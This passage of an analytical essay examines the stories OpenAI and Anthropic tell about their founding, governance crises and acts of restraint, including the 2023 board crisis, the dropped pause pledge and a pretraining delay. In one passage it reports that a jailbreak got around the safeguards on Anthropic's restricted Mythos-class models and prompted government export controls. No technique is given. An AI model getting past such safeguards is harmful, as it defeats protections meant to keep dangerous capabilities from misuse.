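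People usually draw two lessons from the story. The first is that the staff saved the company by standing together. During the crisis, hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman, and many wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Altman said in his blog post everyone had gone back to work "in a more cohesive and positive way". The second lesson is that a board out of touch with the company can destroy it. Fast Company Middle East read Altman's remarks about experience as a hint that the old directors lacked the perspective to govern OpenAI.

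Brockman was still retelling the episode in 2026, on an April podcast titled "Inside the 72 Hours That Almost Killed OpenAI". Podcasts Distilled's summary of the same name (2026) offers lessons about resilience and enduring hardship. The survival story has clear emotional appeal, but it leaves open whether the danger came from the board, which removed one executive, or from the other employees, almost all of whom threatened to leave.

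Brockman and Altman also helped shape what staff believed at the time. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that the two men were calling employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, many people who signed the letter had heard a detailed version of events from Altman's side and only a vague announcement from the board.

### Whether the board's power worked as designed

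Critics of OpenAI say the same events showed that its structure failed when tested. The nonprofit board existed to overrule the business when the mission required it. The directors decided that this was such a case, and even according to OpenAI's summary, they had the legal right to act. In their announcement, they said that most of them were independent and that the independent directors held no shares. They then lost the dispute to people who held shares and to the company's largest investor.

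Nadella's role supports this reading. He kept in close touch with Altman throughout and, according to a remark in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, was instrumental in reinstating him and choosing the new board. Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but it could offer every employee a job, which turned their letter from a protest into a workable plan.

The main objection is that the board used its power badly. It gave staff and partners no warning, never gave Altman a chance to answer, and replaced its own interim chief executive within two days. If it had published even two or three well-documented examples of the conduct it objected to, it might have kept the support of some staff, or at least of Murati. WilmerHale found that the directors did not expect to destabilize the company, which suggests they had thought more about their authority than about how people would react.

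This objection doesn't show that the structure worked. If a board must handle the press, the staff and the investors perfectly to dismiss a chief executive, it will rarely succeed, especially when he knows all three better than the directors do. Altman's podcast remark fairly describes the problem. The law gave the directors a power that in practice depended on employees' consent, and OpenAI had never told the public about this condition.

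During the crisis, Toner told staff that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. Altman later said he respected her courage in saying this but completely disagreed. Her statement follows fairly directly from OpenAI's founding story, in which the company was a means to a mission, though most employees evidently saw the company as something more.

### How far money explains the letter

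OpenAI was a few weeks from completing a deal that would let employees sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. If the company collapsed, an engineer who expected to sell $1 million worth might be left with almost worthless shares, but if Altman returned, the deal would probably go ahead. That engineer would have had a strong reason to sign the employees' letter even if the board was right about Altman. Investors felt the same pressure, and one of the 2023 headlines collected by Gwern is about some of them considering suing the board.

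Employees also risked little by threatening to quit, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. They never had to follow through, so it is unclear whether they meant it. Once several hundred colleagues had signed the letter, refusing could look disloyal.

Money is a weaker explanation for the first day. Brockman, Pachocki and the others who resigned that Friday risked their stakes in OpenAI before Microsoft had made its offer and before anyone could know that Altman would return. The idea of merging with Anthropic angered many employees because it would have put them under a man who had left in protest, a concern that had little to do with the share sale. Employees also had good reason to object, whether or not they owned shares, because the board had asked them to accept a drastic decision without telling them why.

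Nobody has published the evidence that would distinguish between these motives, such as whether employees with few shares were slower to sign. The letter is also poor evidence of confidence in Altman, since Murati and Sutskever both signed it despite having serious doubts about him. The signers all wanted OpenAI to survive, and money, friendship and belief in the mission were all reasons to want that.

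### New directors and departures

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors, with experience at the Gates Foundation, Sony and the grocery company Instacart. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo remained. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more board committees.

These improvements address the lesson Altman drew more than the one McCauley drew. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal and thinks the new board has put more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors.

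Many people who worked on safety soon left OpenAI. In 2024 the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very powerful AI under human control, and its AGI Readiness team, to which Campbell belonged. It offered members of her team other jobs, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. She testified that OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission without such work.

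The departures had other causes besides the crisis. Campbell had watched OpenAI turn from research towards products over several years, and Altman attributes the departures mostly to fast growth, which makes people's interests diverge. But after the failed dismissal, anyone at OpenAI who distrusted Altman could see that the board was unlikely to help. Their main alternative was to leave, as Amodei had.

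### Two more founding stories

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the following month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said that safe superintelligence was the company's mission and its only planned product. They promised to work on safety and capability together, and to protect both from short-term commercial pressure by selling nothing until they had built it.

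This resembles OpenAI's 2015 announcement, in which the founders also expected that having no financial obligations would keep them focused. Sutskever had helped write that story and had seen how it turned out. His new version relies on having no products rather than no shareholders, since Safe Superintelligence is an ordinary company with investors. The investors have agreed to wait, but the founders set up no board like the one Sutskever had sat on and gave outsiders no way to make the investors keep waiting.

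Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and introduced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She and her colleagues said that knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a few labs. They promised to publish research and code and to build systems that people could adapt to their own needs. These promises were close to what many people took the "open" in OpenAI to mean.

Neither Sutskever nor Murati built their new company's public story around the events of November 2023, whereas Anthropic's founders have made their departure from OpenAI the center of theirs. Sutskever and Murati had good reasons to avoid the subject, because each had helped remove Altman and then helped bring him back, which is hard to turn into a simple lesson. The public learned most of what the two thought about the events from their answers to lawyers' questions.

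### The staff revolt of 2026

The slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" could be used to justify opposing Altman or Brockman as easily as supporting them. Employees did object to Brockman's politics in 2026. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts). At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the group.

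On June 1 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a post on the company's political activity for employees. In the published version, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that staff who donated spoke only for themselves. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to report how staff had made Brockman back down.

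The episode is good evidence that some employees still see themselves as a check on their leaders and that leaders sometimes respond, but weaker evidence that the check changes what the company does. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, whose headline takes the phrase "consistently candid" from the old board, reports that an operative for the super PAC Leading the Future had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees later gave more than $215,000 to a rival group that supports stricter safety rules. By comparison, Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million.

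Brockman also kept his power. In August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. The staff got less in 2026 than in 2023, when they had wanted the same thing as the company's most powerful people and its largest investor. This time they were asking one of those people to do something he did not want to do, and they did not threaten to leave together.

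Individual critics were more exposed. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two of whom had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, while OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal memo and a public statement in which the company defended the decision.

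The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of a leak to the press and said OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Until then, they wrote, staff could disagree openly, which was "part of what made OpenAI special". They also defended the right to raise concerns by writing that "OpenAI is not a normal company". Altman had opened his 2025 letter to staff with almost the same words to defend a new corporate structure.

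Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the alleged breach was, since a company may have good reason to fire people who mishandle confidential information. But the risk to employees who speak up depends on how many do it together. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, a term they credit to Wang. OpenAI could not easily dismiss 394 people, just as the old board could not risk losing 700. A researcher who raises a concern alone or with two colleagues doesn't have that protection.

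## Anthropic's accounts of its own restraint

Anthropic tells several stories about giving up an advantage for safety. They are easier to check than its founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI, because each concerns something the company did, or declined to do, at a known time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to serve its mission, and that its track record "validates the overall strategy". That strategy is to build leading models and draw rivals towards safer practices, so he was using past restraint to justify staying at the frontier.

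### The chatbot Anthropic kept private in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Singh writes that Anthropic had about 50 people in the summer of 2022, and that staff were asking on Slack whether to release Claude. Some feared that if it succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing later models. Amodei shared this fear enough to hold Claude back. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and Anthropic formally introduced Claude the following March. When a Time reporter asked Amodei about the decision two years later, he said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do."

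Anthropic itself has stressed a different reason. It later said it had trained the first Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research, according to a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Inside Retail. The two reasons are compatible, since a lab that fears starting a race can use the wait for research. But both accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, when people could see how much Anthropic might have given up. Without documents from 2022, such as the Slack messages, outsiders can't tell how much the fear of a race mattered compared with ordinary concerns, such as whether such a small company could run a chatbot for millions of people.

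According to the same Reuters report, OpenAI had its own chatbot projects, and its officials at one point considered launching an assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. But in mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's project and told staff to build, without delay, the chatbot that became ChatGPT. One person remembered suddenly feeling that they had to ship it within two weeks, according to Daily Sabah.

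If this is right, Anthropic helped start the race it feared even though it released nothing. Altman couldn't know how long Anthropic would wait, and he stood to lose the lead if he guessed wrong. To slow OpenAI down, Anthropic would have had to convince Altman that it was holding back, or not build Claude, which would have meant giving up the research.

The report doesn't show that Amodei chose badly. A public release that summer would probably have alarmed OpenAI sooner and more than the rumors did. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March, the rumors brought ChatGPT forward by about four months. The account also depends on unnamed people recalling events more than three years later. The episode is still reasonable evidence that Anthropic was once willing to let a competitor go first, but it is poor evidence that holding back a release slows a competitor down.

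In 2022 Anthropic accepted second place for the sake of safety, but its attitude to being first has since changed. In March 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, though it did not promise to continue this practice. By 2026 Amodei was arguing that his "race to the top" works better for the company in the lead, although he acknowledged that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes complaints by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic had responded to a White House accord on superintelligence by saying "you can't do safety from second place".

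Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the White House response better. The company can argue that in 2022 it still had a chance to avoid starting a public race, while by 2026 the race was well under way. That is a fair reason to behave differently, but it means the 2022 decision no longer shows what Anthropic will do when it has the best model.

### Mythos and the comparison with GPT-2

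In April 2026 Anthropic again held back a model from general release. It said that Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding security flaws in software, and at first offered it only to selected organizations that could use it to repair their systems. Masnick wrote on the technology blog Techdirt that this was "the greatest marketing hype ever or an appropriate level of caution", depending on one's perspective, and thought the truth was probably in between.

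OpenAI heard both judgments when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, while Amodei and Jack Clark still worked there. With both GPT-2 and Mythos, the developer alone decided who could use the model and advertised its power while most outsiders could not test it. Supporters of the Mythos decision can therefore cite GPT-2 as an early trial of careful release, and critics can cite it as an early false alarm.

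The evidence of danger was much easier to verify for Mythos than for GPT-2. OpenAI worried that people might use GPT-2 to deceive others, and had to estimate that risk from surveys of how credible readers found its text. When Mythos finds a security flaw, the people who maintain the software can reproduce it. Masnick had heard from people in the industry that Mythos was good and useful, though not magical. Their experience doesn't prove that a general release would have caused serious harm, since defenders can use the same ability to fix flaws. But it is a reason to give defenders access first, because attackers can't use a flaw that has already been repaired. GPT-2's early partners could study fake text, but had no comparable way to protect the public from it.

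The two models also reached the public differently. In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5, still only to vetted companies, and made Fable 5, which it called a "Mythos-class" model with extra safeguards, available to everyone else. When a Fable user's request looked dangerous, Anthropic's system switched the user to a weaker model. OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 without such safeguards once it thought the added risk was small, whereas Anthropic still considered the underlying ability dangerous and relied on safeguards to keep it from people who might misuse it.

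On June 12 Anthropic shut off both models after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. Masnick writes that a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

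The shutdown weakens the comparison with GPT-2 as a false alarm. In 2019 critics said OpenAI had been too cautious, whereas in June 2026 the government objected that Anthropic had not been cautious enough. But a jailbreak doesn't show that anyone was harmed, and the administration was not a neutral judge, because it had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the winter.

The Mythos releases are good evidence that Anthropic still practices restraint. Anthropic restricted a model in April and kept the least restricted version from the general public in June, and Amodei counts the delay among the choices that cost the company commercially. It is uncertain how much the delay cost, because a product that only selected organizations can use may also attract customers.

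Anthropic's restraint is narrower now than it was in 2022. It still limits who can misuse a model, but it no longer keeps quiet about what the model can do. In 2022, some of its staff wanted to keep Claude from public view so that other labs would not hurry. In April 2026, Anthropic announced what Mythos could do before most people could use it, which showed its rivals what they had to match.

### The promise to pause

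Anthropic made its most definite promise of restraint in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up.

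Like OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival, this commitment specified a sacrifice and the conditions for making it. It also left the company to judge whether those conditions had arisen. But staff and outsiders could at least quote the rule to Anthropic's leaders and ask why it did not apply.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and a system of risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. By the end of May it had revised the policy three more times.

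Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

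The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, since its founders had started the company on the assumption that others would build powerful AI whatever they did. A promise to pause also matters most when rivals keep going, because that is when pausing means losing ground. Anthropic withdrew the promise because of that situation.

A defender could say that a promise the company no longer expected to keep was worse than no promise, because governments and other labs might rely on it. Anthropic at least changed the text openly and gave its reasons, whereas a company that decouples its statements from its conduct keeps an attractive policy but ignores it. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But a binding commitment is supposed to limit flexibility, and people who trusted Anthropic more because of the promise can't get back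 what they gave in return, such as years of work.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything, reasoning that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, "why should anyone else?" This is a particular problem for the race to the top, because others may follow a retreat as well as a good example. GovAI credits frameworks like the RSP with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union, which is some of the best evidence that others follow a good example.

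The RSP has kept its name, and some of its practices, such as publishing risk assessments, have arguably expanded. Anthropic can still decide to stop training a model, but the policy no longer requires it to pause.

### The contract Anthropic lost

In the same week, Anthropic was refusing to loosen a different limit, its restrictions on military use, even though the Pentagon reportedly threatened to end a $200 million contract unless it did. According to the Miami Herald, it was unclear whether the dispute was related to the change to the RSP.

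Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise in writing that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to list the company as a supply-chain risk, according to Li (2026) in the Chinese outlet Huxiu. Anthropic held to its terms and lost the contract.

OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some of its staff asked whether their leaders had given in to the government. DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal* reports that at least one left for Anthropic. Altman later said the company should not have rushed its announcement, which had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Google accepted broad terms for classified work that April.

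This is the best evidence for Anthropic's account of itself. The limits were specific, a powerful customer objected to them, and Anthropic accepted the loss when competitors were willing to do the work. It had also been willing to serve the military and objected only to particular uses, whereas a general refusal would have required no sacrifice.

The direct cost was modest, however. Li puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $60 billion by September 2026. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been about 2% of the lower figure. The threatened listing could have cost much more by discouraging other government suppliers from using Claude. Anthropic also gained a reputation for standing firm, which helps it recruit. These benefits don't make the refusal insincere, since the company could not have known in advance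 that they would outweigh the damage.

The refusal is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would pause training. A company that turns down a contract loses that contract, but one that pauses for a long time could lose its place among the leading labs. In one week of February 2026, Anthropic kept a limit that could lose it a contract and gave up one that could have required a long pause. A general willingness to make sacrifices doesn't fit both decisions, so anyone predicting Anthropic's behavior should ask what it would lose by a particular act of restraint.

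The dispute is also a disappointing result for the race to the top. Other companies took the work on looser terms, so the Pentagon still had access to advanced AI. Anthropic may have encouraged employees elsewhere to object, but its example did not prevent those agreements.

### From a promise to a campaign

In June 2026, after dropping its own promise to pause, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development. The mechanism would be loosely modeled on nuclear arms control, and the leading labs would all take part and show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down, saying of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

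In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit", but that developers now had to improve their models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed within the day. Their agreement suggests that Amodei can influence what competitors say, though none of them committed to a particular delay.

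Anthropic was more guarded with investors. Mowshowitz concluded from the document it filed before selling shares that the company would let in outside evaluators on its own, but would otherwise slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He also found that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, and that Anthropic expected to lose to rivals without it. A securities filing has to describe what could hurt the business, so it sounds less idealistic than an essay. But investors who had read only the filing would not have expected Anthropic to slow down alone.

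Amodei made his fullest case for the company's record in October, when he replied to Calvin. Both men listed things that Anthropic had done in the past year. Amodei's list included the following:

- support for a California AI safety law
- strict filters against biological misuse
- the delayed release of Mythos
- the clash with the Pentagon
- a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund

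He said these costly choices far outweighed Calvin's list, which included the weaker RSP, $500 billion in deals for computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and admitted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

Neither list can settle the matter, because each man chose his own examples and the examples can't be measured on a common scale. A more useful test is what a company interested only in profit would have done in each case. Such a company would probably not have backed AI regulation in California when that was unpopular. Amodei also cites Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports to China, but this is weaker evidence, because the limits also hold back Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations,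 some of them not public, forced Anthropic to act as it did. If he is right, Anthropic did not freely choose some of the actions on Amodei's list.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists declared it "not a safe AI company". In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, they accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale still raised more than $81 billion.

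The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction from AI. They also included Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. They would probably disagree about how a safe company would behave, but they agreed that Anthropic's story did not match its conduct. The organizers wrote that Anthropic's rivals were also racing to build superintelligence, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

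Some of their charges are better supported than others. The signers say Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges. It did weaken them, but it announced the new RSP in a blog post that news outlets covered widely. The charge that it is racing towards self-improving AI fits Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing. Amodei had moved closer to his critics on regulation by the end of the month, when he wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed. The statement doesn't mention the lost Pentagon contract or the restrictions on Mythos. It is a strong argument against taking Anthropic's reputation on trust, but it doesn't establish that the company is less safe than its competitors, and the signers don't claim that it is.

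### Six weeks

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment work.

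As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The mathematician Olle Häggström found Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) he wrote that Amodei was now offering to slow to 85.

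The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The postponement is so short because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models during the delay, and use what they learn when the big run begins.

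*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives. Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can still use the previous AI model during a wait, and that it is only slightly worse. The table assumes that developers continue to observe each waiting period as AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The estimates are very uncertain, and they don't confirm each other because both come from the same group's modeling.

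| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |

These figures undermine any claim that Anthropic has slowed AI development much. But Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment before training a more powerful model, and six weeks of work on those could be valuable even if the model's abilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Lifland, who favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, still thought the essay was a step in the right direction and that the 14-day wait would be useful practice.

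Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it would more likely have fallen if shareholders had expected the delay to be very expensive. The transfer of staff may be the more telling sacrifice. Schein would look at where leaders put their people, and engineers who work on alignment are not currently making the next model more powerful.

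The delay is evidence that Anthropic still restrains itself, particularly because it acted alone a month after its filing had suggested it would not. But this restraint differs from the kind it promised in 2023. Under the old RSP, failing to meet safety requirements was supposed to trigger a pause, whereas in November the company's leaders chose when to delay and the minimum length of the delay. After some earlier, temporary slowdowns at Anthropic, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic could partly meet that demand in January if, before training begins, it publishes the higher standard it set for the new model and evidence that it has met that standard.

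## How the stories reach staff and what is known of their effect

Most people at a leading AI lab did not witness the events in its founding story. Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI for just over a year, during which the staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000. Willison (2025) quotes his estimate that this put him in "the top 30% by tenure". If so, about 2,100 of his colleagues had been there for less time. They joined after both the founding in 2015 and the attempt to remove Altman in 2023, and knew about these events only from what other people told them.

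### What recruits hear

Anthropic tells people its story before they apply. In 2025 its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, included a film in which the co-founders discuss the company's origins and the "race to the top". The last of the seven values listed on the page was to put the mission first, as "the final arbiter in our decisions".

*Building Anthropic*, which Anthropic filmed in 2024, fits the description of that film. In it, the founders recall generating fake news articles with GPT-2 in an English airport and realizing that the model could have huge policy implications. One says the GPT-2 release was good for the group because they did a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" together before doing a much larger one, Anthropic. The founders thus treat the release as practice for starting Anthropic, whereas OpenAI has cited it as an example of outsized caution and Brundage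 as an early case of iterative deployment.

A founder also calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "the holy document for Anthropic". He compares it to the US Constitution, which he thinks keeps the country on course partly because people get angry when someone violates it. He also says such a document is worth many drafts, so he expected it to change. A recruit who saw the film could still reasonably have concluded that the policy would be hard to weaken, but in February 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's commitment to pause.

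Every candidate also has a culture interview. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. Meyer writes in *Mission as Management* that employees can conduct these interviews after 30 days at the company if they have completed multi-stage training on its culture. Schein thought that newcomers learn a group's deeper assumptions only after insiders accept them as members. An interviewer who joined last month can probably tell whether a candidate fits Anthropic's stated values, but may not yet know how closely the company follows them.

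### What staff hear

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he speaks to all of Anthropic for an hour every two weeks, working from a three- or four-page document, and then answers questions. Staff call this the Dario Vision Quest, a name he resisted because it sounded as if he were going off to smoke peyote. He covers the company's models and products, the rest of the industry and world politics. He also writes on a Slack channel, often about concerns staff raise in internal surveys. He estimated that he spends a third of his time, or maybe 40%, on the company's culture.

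Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, reports these remarks alongside Anthropic's decision that month to drop its pledge to pause. Staff could ask Amodei about that decision at his next talk, which they can't do with a written list of values. But he also had good reason to persuade them that the mission had not changed, and outsiders rarely learn what he says in these talks.

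OpenAI has published one of its more important internal messages, the 2025 letter in which Altman told staff that OpenAI would never be a normal company. Because it did so while changing its legal structure, investors and regulators were also part of the audience.

### What everyone else hears

Some audiences hear a gentler version of the story. In 2026, Daniela Amodei told business students at Stanford that Anthropic's founders were "running towards something versus running away from something" (McDowell 2026). Her brother now says his main reason for leaving OpenAI was distrust of colleagues there. Both accounts may be true, but hers leaves out the distrust. Many of the students were about to look for jobs, so the talk could also attract recruits.

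She has also spoken to investors. On a podcast from the investment firm Sixth Street, she said that Anthropic's planning now included asking whether it could help eradicate polio in 2027 and 2028. Investors then repeat the story. In June, four months after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, the investment manager Natixis (2026) described the company as "a preemptive defense against mission drift" that had built safeguards "from day one".

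After its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI told members of the OpenAI Forum, a community it runs, that the new company had the same mission as the foundation overseeing it. One speaker added that easier access to capital could decide whether OpenAI drove technological change or was "just one of the companies doing so".

Chief executives write their essays mainly for the public and governments. Amodei told Patel that ordinary people had no idea how soon powerful AI might arrive, and that he was trying to change this through his long memos and talks with policymakers. Employees can read the essays too, and may expect their leaders to act consistently with them.

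Books are harder for a lab to control. Hassabis explained his reasoning about governance boards to his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, and Google could not edit the resulting book. Alex Turner publicly disputed the account Hassabis gave in it. Nobody outside the labs knows how many employees read such books.

### Two studies of what the labs publish

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The first is about 1,000 words long and the second about 10,000. Barkett reads them closely for what their wording takes for granted and leaves out, and finds four moves in both:

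- **Disclaiming prophecy and then prophesying.** Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets, then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan and eliminate most cancer.
- **Making AGI look inevitable.** Altman presents an "Intelligence Age" as the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up decades of bets and disputes as "deep learning worked".
- **Admitting risks without letting them matter.** Altman concedes that the story won't be entirely positive, but says in the same sentence that the benefits are tremendous.
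- **Making the company seem necessary.** Neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors, but both describe a future that seems to require companies like theirs.

Barkett argues that rivals have good reason to sound different from each other, so the similarity must come partly from the position they share. Both companies build a powerful technology under light regulation and need the public to accept their authority. The argument is plausible, but two essays are too few to establish it. Amodei worked at OpenAI for years and published his essay a few weeks after Altman's, so shared background or imitation could explain much of the resemblance. Barkett accepts that imitation may have contributed and that there is no comparable company against which to test the argument. Amodei's open discussion of Anthropic's revenue and its lead over competitors in November 2026 also suggests that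 the fourth move is optional.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied far more text, but less closely. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dated December 2015 to July 2025. They counted groups of related words, used software to find recurring themes, and read the documents that mentioned ethics. The table shows their website counts for selected years.

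| Term | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Safe, safety, safely | 13 | 121 | 64 | 687 |
| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 386 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 40 |
| Benefit humanity | 0 | 4 | 1 | 18 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) used any form of the word "ethics". The article that used it most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title had included the word. Among research publications, 17% used it, and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and that this favors technical staff over social scientists and affected communities.

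Their counts support only part of this. OpenAI never really adopted a vocabulary of ethics on its website, so it did not abandon one. The site did not mention ethics at all from 2015 to 2018, and mentioned it most in 2024. OpenAI did write much more about safety and risk over time. But the counts are totals, so some of the growth may only mean that OpenAI was publishing more.

Word counts can mislead in other ways. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly in the technical sense of a rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. Some 2019 mentions of "safety" came from Safety Gym, a piece of software.

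Even a perfect count of safety mentions would not show what OpenAI did about safety. Its website mentioned safety more often in 2024 than in any other year studied, but that year it also disbanded two safety teams and cut safety from the mission statement in its tax filing. Some of the new language did describe real activity, such as a new safety committee. A researcher would need to know about budgets, staffing and delayed releases to find out whether safety work grew or shrank.

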